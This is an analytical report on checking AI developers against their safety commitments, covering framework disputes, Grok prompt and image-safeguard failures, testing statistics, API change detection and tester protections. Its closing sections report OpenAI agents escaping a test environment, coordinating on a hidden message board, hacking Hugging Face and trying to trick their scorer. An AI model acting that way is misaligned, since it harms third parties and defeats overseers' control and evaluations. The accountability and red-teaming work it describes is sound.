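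Silence helps a company more when it is checked only against its own rules. If Larkfield had made its edit before the release, Watchtower would have little basis for listing the nine-day test as a violation. Gallagher expects the same problem with outside audits. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

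## Checking a model release against the developer's own rules

An outsider can also compare a developer's policy with what the developer says about a particular model. If the policy requires a safeguard once a model reaches a certain capability level, and the company announces that a new model has reached it, the safeguard should be in place. Anyone can run this check on release day using only public documents.

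Suppose Larkfield still has its thirty-day testing rule. The checker first finds the rule in the version of the framework in force on the release date and notes what triggers it, in this case a model that could help a user make a biological weapon. She then looks in the system card for Larkfield's own statement that the model fits this description, because otherwise she would have to prove it herself. Next she looks in the card for how long outside testers worked. If the card lists nine days, she has found a violation. If it doesn't give a length, she has found only a gap, and she has to ask Larkfield to explain it.

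### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The relevant rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

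A table in the framework lists what OpenAI must do at each level. If a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, the company must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment." A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or disabling the software that monitors it. These safeguards are meant to contain the model, while others in the table are meant to stop malicious users.

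OpenAI said publicly that the model had triggered the rule. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the release the first that the company is treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out. Altman was less cautious, writing on X that it was the company's first model to hit "high" (Fortune, 2026).

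The system card describes many safeguards against malicious users, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring of conversations and identity checks. Its account of misalignment is much weaker. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. The framework requires OpenAI to show in a Safeguards Report that its protections are sufficient, and OpenAI concedes that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a report on internal use.

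In a note in the same section, OpenAI says it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company says it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

Within five days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53. According to Nolan, the group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

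Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied on X that OpenAI's criteria did not look ambiguous to him. He said the company seemed to be calling them ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it first.

### Which reading the text supports

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column of the framework's table that describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both these cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, doesn't mention autonomy.

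OpenAI's reading has some basis. The heading of the safeguards column calls them "guidelines", and the framework tells staff to choose safeguards by working out how the described risk could come about. A model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to escape and sabotage the company, so OpenAI might reasonably think safeguards against this are unnecessary.

However, an appendix to the framework covers this situation. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, including that the model lacks the autonomy to do so. OpenAI can therefore meet the requirement this way, but it has to demonstrate the lack of autonomy, and the appendix suggests using evaluations of long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI says it had no robust evaluations of that kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command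 line.

An earlier reading also supports the Midas Project. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch summarised the rule in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with High cybersecurity capability. It added the word "probably", so the text may not have been perfectly clear even to a careful reader who wasn't accusing OpenAI of breaking it. Zvi Mowshowitz found the wording unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into it separately and found the company's explanation unconvincing.

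On either reading, whether OpenAI complied depends on how sure it had to be that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and Mowshowitz argues that it should have applied the same standard to autonomy.

The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, saw GPT-5.3-Codex continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But when the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI may well have been right that the model couldn't act alone for long enough to be dangerous, but it hadn't shown this in the way its framework describes.

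OpenAI therefore probably broke its framework. The rule covers only large-scale internal use, and OpenAI didn't report in the system card how widely staff used the model. But this condition was probably met, because OpenAI didn't dispute the point and its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools.

This condition also makes the detection lag uncertain, because the rule applies from the start of large-scale internal use and the system card gives no date for that. The Midas Project spoke up within five days of the public release, but the breach may have begun weeks earlier. Readers may overlook this earlier period because Nolan writes that the safeguards seemed to be missing "before deployment", which could be taken to mean before the public release.

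### The law and the attorney general

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so breaking its Preparedness Framework wouldn't necessarily break the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so it is unclear whether it already applied in February. If it did, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework was never legally binding. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as binding under California law, but in July called that framework voluntary.

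California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, hasn't publicly taken a side. In February his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, but the investigation he discussed concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

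His later actions against OpenAI have mainly concerned the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents. They include a formal investigation, a subpoena served around the start of October and a lawsuit filed in November. By the end of that month, he had not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, so a confidential inquiry is possible. The Midas Project's legal claim has so far been neither confirmed nor refuted.

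### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI made its rule much easier to check by including a number. The framework it published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%.

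Zach Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch, spotted the mismatch. The Information reported it at the end of September, at least four weeks after the release and in the same week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". But The Information based its report on company documents that an outside watchdog could compare, so xAI can't have kept the evidence secret, even if it didn't draw attention to it.

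xAI's defence was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model that writes and runs code on its own may be harder to keep under control than a chatbot. The defence would also need an exception for coding models in the policy, and Gallagher's account mentions none. On that account, this was a breach, and a clearer one than OpenAI's because nobody disputes the score or the limit. SB 53 wasn't yet in force.

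A numerical limit can also become a target. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she places it just below the limit, so she presumably means the share of lies. A model that lies in almost half of the test's cases therefore still satisfies the rule. The score doesn't show whether xAI tried to make the model more honest or only worked on it until it passed.

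Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance" but does not specify how large an increase counts. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's version of a system card), and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. But she can't prove it from public documents, and if Google did run the extra evaluations,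 it may have kept its promise without publishing them.

### Whether OpenAI had already reached Critical

In July 2026 several AI safety advocates argued that OpenAI had passed a much more serious threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*). Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

A model qualifies as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Once a model qualifies, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

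Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading supported the same conclusion, because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-days (previously undiscovered flaws). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the level, but promised a technical report.

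Johnston conceded that the flaws the models exploited might not cover "all severity levels". A single attack is also little evidence of what a model could do to many critical systems. The other definition fits the attack better, because the framework gives operations that use new zero-days as an example of novel attacks, and the models used a new zero-day to reach the internet. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

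It is less clear that the targets were well defended. KQED reports that the models used stolen credentials, among other things, to get into Hugging Face. Bonta's office describes OpenAI's test environment as "flawed and exploitable", according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, the escape is weaker evidence that the models were Critical, because a less capable model might also have got out. The public facts don't establish that either model was Critical. But OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that level, and by the same standard it would have needed good evidence that the unreleased model was below Critical.

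On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra was not one of the models in the July argument, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that it "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". It also says that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High, but doesn't mention the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

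In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. This implied that the unreleased model hadn't reached Critical, so it didn't confirm what the advocates had said in July. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI has described the unreleased model only as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

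It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt development. In August it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and it reported a two-week pause in some training, but it began releasing the model in early September. The framework lets work resume once OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, but sets no minimum for them and doesn't require an outsider to approve them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it didn't commit to doing so.

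Johnston made another argument in July that doesn't depend on the Critical level. In February OpenAI had said High cyber capability required misalignment safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days. So at least GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, seemed to need those safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. This argument is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because both sides accept the rule. It still doesn't prove a breach, since a test may not count as large-scale internal use, and OpenAI may have had safeguards that failed.

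### What makes a rule checkable

A rule is easiest to check when it states both the threshold and the safeguard. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word in its second and third tiers for cyber risk, but it doesn't list the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations", so nobody reading the GPT-5.3-Codex system card could have shown that a particular safeguard was missing under that rule.

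Anyone checking a release needs to know which rules applied at the time, so the rules need dates. The first page of the Preparedness Framework says it was last updated on 15 April 2025, so anyone can see that it predates GPT-5.3-Codex. The Frontier Governance Framework has no date, so outsiders can't tell which of OpenAI's two frameworks the company was legally required to follow in February.

The checker also needs the developer to report what it found and did. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release. It did so for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project based much of its case on what OpenAI disclosed about the weak monitoring. Mowshowitz points out that SB 53 can therefore punish a company for making good commitments and admitting that it hasn't met them. A law could reduce this problem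 by setting minimum standards for frameworks and system cards.

OpenAI's promise to publish covers only models that it releases, so it doesn't require a system card for an internal model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders couldn't have asked whether that model was Critical if it hadn't broken into another company.

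## Inferring safeguard lapses from model behaviour and exposed system prompts

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on what its developer publishes. The model's behaviour can show that a safeguard failed, but rarely why. Sometimes outsiders can also read the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. This can show that somebody at the company wrote a particular instruction.

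### How to confirm a system prompt

Language models can generate convincing but false text, so what looks like Larkfield's system prompt may be invented. One check is whether different users get the same wording in separate conversations, since invented text would usually vary. Even if the wording matches, the model might be repeating an old prompt it memorised from the internet.

Testers can also check whether the chatbot follows the text's instructions. This works best with an unusual instruction, such as never to mention a certain competitor. Testing an instruction to be polite proves little, because most chatbots are polite anyway. The best confirmation is an acknowledgement from the company.

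Even a confirmed system prompt shows only some of a chatbot's safeguards. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many run separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Suppose Larkfield has promised that its chatbot won't help anyone make a biological weapon, and its system prompt doesn't mention weapons. A critic who called this a breach might be wrong, because training or filters could still stop the chatbot from helping. A public chatbot's prompt also provides no information about the models that Larkfield uses internally.

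An instruction that contradicts a safety promise is stronger evidence of a lapse than the absence of an instruction to keep it. But, as with Meta's leaked chatbot rules, testers still need to check how the model behaves.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, went wrong three times in 2025 in ways that users could see.

On 23 February, X users reported that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, confirmed the change the same day and said it was "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). He blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone, and said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the instruction.

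Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real, but outsiders can't check whether one employee acted alone. How long the edit went undetected is also unknown, because neither report gives its date. The Decoder wrote that such censorship would contradict promises Musk had made, though an instruction about political sources is quite different from the testing and security pledges that AI companies have made to governments.

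Users were the first to notice Grok's behaviour. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes how, for several hours on 14 May, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Two days later, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt early on 14 May, The Decoder (2025) reported. The edit bypassed the company's review process and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies.

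xAI then made promises of its own. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. In the statement that IT-Online quotes, xAI said the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Outsiders can partly check this promise by comparing the published text with Grok's behaviour, but they can't see the review process or the team.

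The July failure showed how much a published prompt can leave unexplained. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed the public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and anyone following the published prompts had an obvious reason to suspect the new instruction.

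However, xAI blamed an update in its apology late on Friday 11 July. It said the update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. Maginative (2025) dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, after the new instruction had appeared. Musk gave a third explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying model, which the prompt only steers. Czopek also thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed.

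All three causes could have contributed, but the public could read only the prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reviews such incidents and describes even the July case as a modified system prompt, which suggests that the faulty code may have given Grok extra instructions. If it did, a published prompt without them would have been incomplete.

The public evidence shows that July was a serious accident, but not that xAI had broken its May promises. xAI had published the "politically incorrect" instruction, and reviewers can approve a bad change. The monitoring team may have existed but reacted too slowly.

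### Retesting Grok's image tools

At the start of 2026, X users were using Grok to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors, according to DW. The sample shows what users made with Grok, but not how often Grok refused.

xAI responded in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who, as Fortune (2026) noted, would in theory be easier to identify if they misused it. Anyone who tested only X would have concluded that free users had lost the feature. But the separate Grok app still made images for them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

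On 14 January X announced further curbs. Researchers and journalists immediately tested them and found that the standalone app and website could still produce "undress" images, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*.

Nine journalists carried out the most systematic retest and published their results on 3 February in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to the full story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the six men and three women, in the US and Britain, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses and told it that the subjects hadn't consented.

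Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, after the reporters had asked xAI for comment, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%.

xAI might have improved something between the two rounds, but the numbers can't show it. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. The reporters asked xAI what it had changed, and the company didn't answer. It repeatedly sent a reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

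X announced the curbs on the day the first round began, so some early prompts may have reached Grok before the changes took full effect. That timing can't explain the 29 failures in the second round, two weeks later.

The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined them all. These refusals show that not every chatbot would have complied with the reporters' requests.

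The reporters showed that a safeguard was missing, but whether X or xAI broke a promise is harder to say, because that depends on what X's announcement covered. The announced changes included blocking sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, and the reporters found that Grok's public account was producing fewer of them. Most of their evidence concerns the chatbot, which that restriction didn't clearly cover. X also promised restrictions in places "where such content is illegal" but didn't name those places. Britain might be one, since users there can face prosecution for creating such images, but the published totals don't separate the British tests from the American ones.

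### How many tests are enough

The rival chatbots' clean record doesn't show that they always refuse such requests. Even if the reporters gave ChatGPT 55 prompts and it refused them all, it could still comply with about 5% of similar requests.

To see why, suppose a model fails on a share p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

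(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If a million people a day made the same kind of request, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

A single failure can disprove a promise that a model will *never* do something. But developers seldom promise that, and a tester has to compare two versions of a model to show that a safeguard has become weaker. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot refused 98% of dangerous requests in March, and a tester suspects that an update has lowered this to 94%. That drop would triple the share of dangerous requests that get through, from 2% to 6%.

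The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting such a drop if it is real (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of raising an alarm if nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.94 × 0.06) / (0.98 − 0.94)² ≈ 370.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 370 prompts per version, the tester would expect about seven failures before the update and 22 after. With only 100, she would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a drop from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800 prompts per version.

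A group that tests 20 unchanged models for changes in behaviour at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat the test with new prompts before publishing any alarming result.

### Why two careful testers can disagree

These calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the requests that matter. Real tests rarely come close.

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Asking one dangerous question 370 times gives a precise estimate of how often the chatbot answers it, but little evidence of how it handles other dangerous requests. A tester needs many different prompts and ideally several attempts at each.

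A tester's prompts have to resemble the requests she wants to draw conclusions about. The Reuters reporters wrote theirs to be plainly abusive, so the 82% failure rate they found applies to requests like those, not to everything people ask Grok to do with a photograph. A fixed set of prompts still works for comparing two versions, as long as the developer hasn't trained the newer one on the same questions, so testers often keep some prompts secret.

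Companies may also release an update to a small share of users first or, as X announced it would, apply different rules in different countries. Two people who send the same prompt on the same day can then get different results without either making a mistake, so a useful report records the product, account type, country and time of each test.

A series of bugs at Anthropic in August 2025 showed how confusing it can be to infer faults from a model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a fault introduced on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If those requests had been random, a tester sending 100 prompts would have had a 55% chance of hitting the fault at least once. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay there, and some people got bad answers repeatedly while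 others saw nothing unusual.

A routine change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem. Users had been reporting it since early August, but the company couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual complaints. It published its explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

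In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. A user who had noticed worse answers at busy times could reasonably have suspected that it did. If Anthropic's account is right, the answers had become worse for a different reason.

### Detecting a silent change through an API

Repeating hundreds of prompts every day is expensive, so it helps to know when a model has changed. Much of the research on detecting such changes concerns APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. Companies sell API access to their own models and to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

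Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison between two piles of text. One pile comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the API, in response to the same prompts. They score how well two answers match by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculate

distance = average match within pile A + average match within pile B − 2 × average match between A and B.

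If both piles of answers come from the same model with the same settings, the distance between them should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, researchers repeat the calculation on many pairs of piles from the trusted copy. In simulations that compared answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts gave the test a median power of 77% to detect changes such as compressing the model to save money.

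They then audited 31 API services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output.

Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. He and his co-authors say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. They also released their code and data, so sceptics can repeat the audit.

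The method may let a tester notice that a model has been retrained without asking it anything dangerous, because extra training for one purpose tends to affect a model's answers elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a little extra training on computer code, they could detect the difference from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. The method wouldn't detect the removal of a separate filter that acts only on dangerous requests. If Larkfield switched off its filter for biological weapons, its model would continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before.

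Later methods are far cheaper. Some APIs return both the token the model chose and the probabilities it gave to the most likely options. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 API services every hour, for more than four months in all, and watched for lasting shifts in these probabilities. They estimate that this costs 14 cents a year at one API's prices, compared with $146 for hourly monitoring with Gao and colleagues' test. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and one in xAI's Grok 4.

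Most of the companies asked about earlier suspected changes didn't explain them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, reported probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without using the probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Even at the minimum randomness setting, the model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

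An unchanged model can also give the same token three times in a row, as a fair coin does one time in four. But if a tester runs five such prompts three times each, the chance that all five will each produce three matching answers is only about one in a thousand. The researchers monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when it redirected users from an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. Another entry may explain two more.

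That leaves at least five of the eight changes unexplained, though the reasons may well be innocent. *API-TAIL* (2026) is one of several newer methods that try to tell legitimate settings from a swapped model. It covers providers that secretly use a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. But the tester needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models like those behind ChatGPT.

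Distinguishing a swapped model from the same model on different settings remains difficult. In the experiments in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between low and high reasoning effort.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could make detection harder still by recognising test questions and sending only those to the promised model. That provider may be a reseller rather than the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes unofficial resellers whose supposed GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service. A researcher who tested safeguards through such a reseller could wrongly blame OpenAI for the reseller's deception.

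Even a confirmed change in a developer's own model is rarely a breach, because developers seldom promise that a model will stay the same. Detecting a change is mainly useful for deciding when to test. If a cheap monitor showed that Larkfield's model had changed on Tuesday night, the tester could run her 370 prompts on Wednesday and compare the results with March. She could also measure the detection lag from the date of the change.

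### Legal protection for testers

A tester has to make dangerous requests to check whether a model still refuses them. Companies' terms of service usually forbid such requests, and a company can close her account. It could also sue her, as X has sued research groups that studied its platform.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to independent researchers who work in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not take legal action over their research, and under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for it. The technical safe harbour matters as much as the legal one, because a researcher who loses access can't repeat a test after an update.

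The hard part is telling researchers from people who want the dangerous answer. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues borrow their definition of good faith from the US Justice Department's policy on computer security research and extend it to tests of any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. Under this definition, the tester must aim to find or fix a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve safety.

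Researchers who argue that current rules discourage research draw much of their evidence from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They also cite a published case in which researchers lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and report that some researchers choose milder tests for fear of the consequences. If that is common, outsiders know less about the most important safeguards than about the others.

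Some companies give selected researchers special access, and governments test some models by agreement. Longpre and colleagues object that companies that choose their own testers can favour people who share their views, and that well-connected applicants seem to do better. Such access is still useful for tests that need more than a public account.

A developer could offer testers a safe harbour, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them. The Reuters reporters used photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and didn't ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law on abusive images might cover. Their results don't show whether Grok would have refused those requests.

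## Victims, governments, evaluators and the companies themselves

Testing a public chatbot reveals little about the models that a developer uses only internally. One such model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days, through monitoring software that uses AI to separate real warnings from noise. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from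 an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model. The public still didn't know whose agent it was when Axios reported the story in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own systems, which they had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

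OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026) says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the sentence directly follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had found and stopped days before OpenAI's alert.

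OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down and tightened some controls, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

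OpenAI learned on 20 July of its part in the attack, but some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were getting around their restrictions. The earlier dates matter more for judging whether OpenAI broke a promise. California's lawsuit alleges that the company had assured the public of constant oversight. The alert of 27 June could help either side, because somebody was watching but OpenAI let the test continue.

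### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

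The three investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since the investigators had no direct access to its systems and depended on the company for data.

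However, the investigators had agreed to study what the agents did, and largely left aside OpenAI's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The decision of 27 June therefore fell within that period, but the agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. No independent party checked OpenAI's claim that in early July its incident-response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

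OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that they had noted any other removal important to their conclusions.

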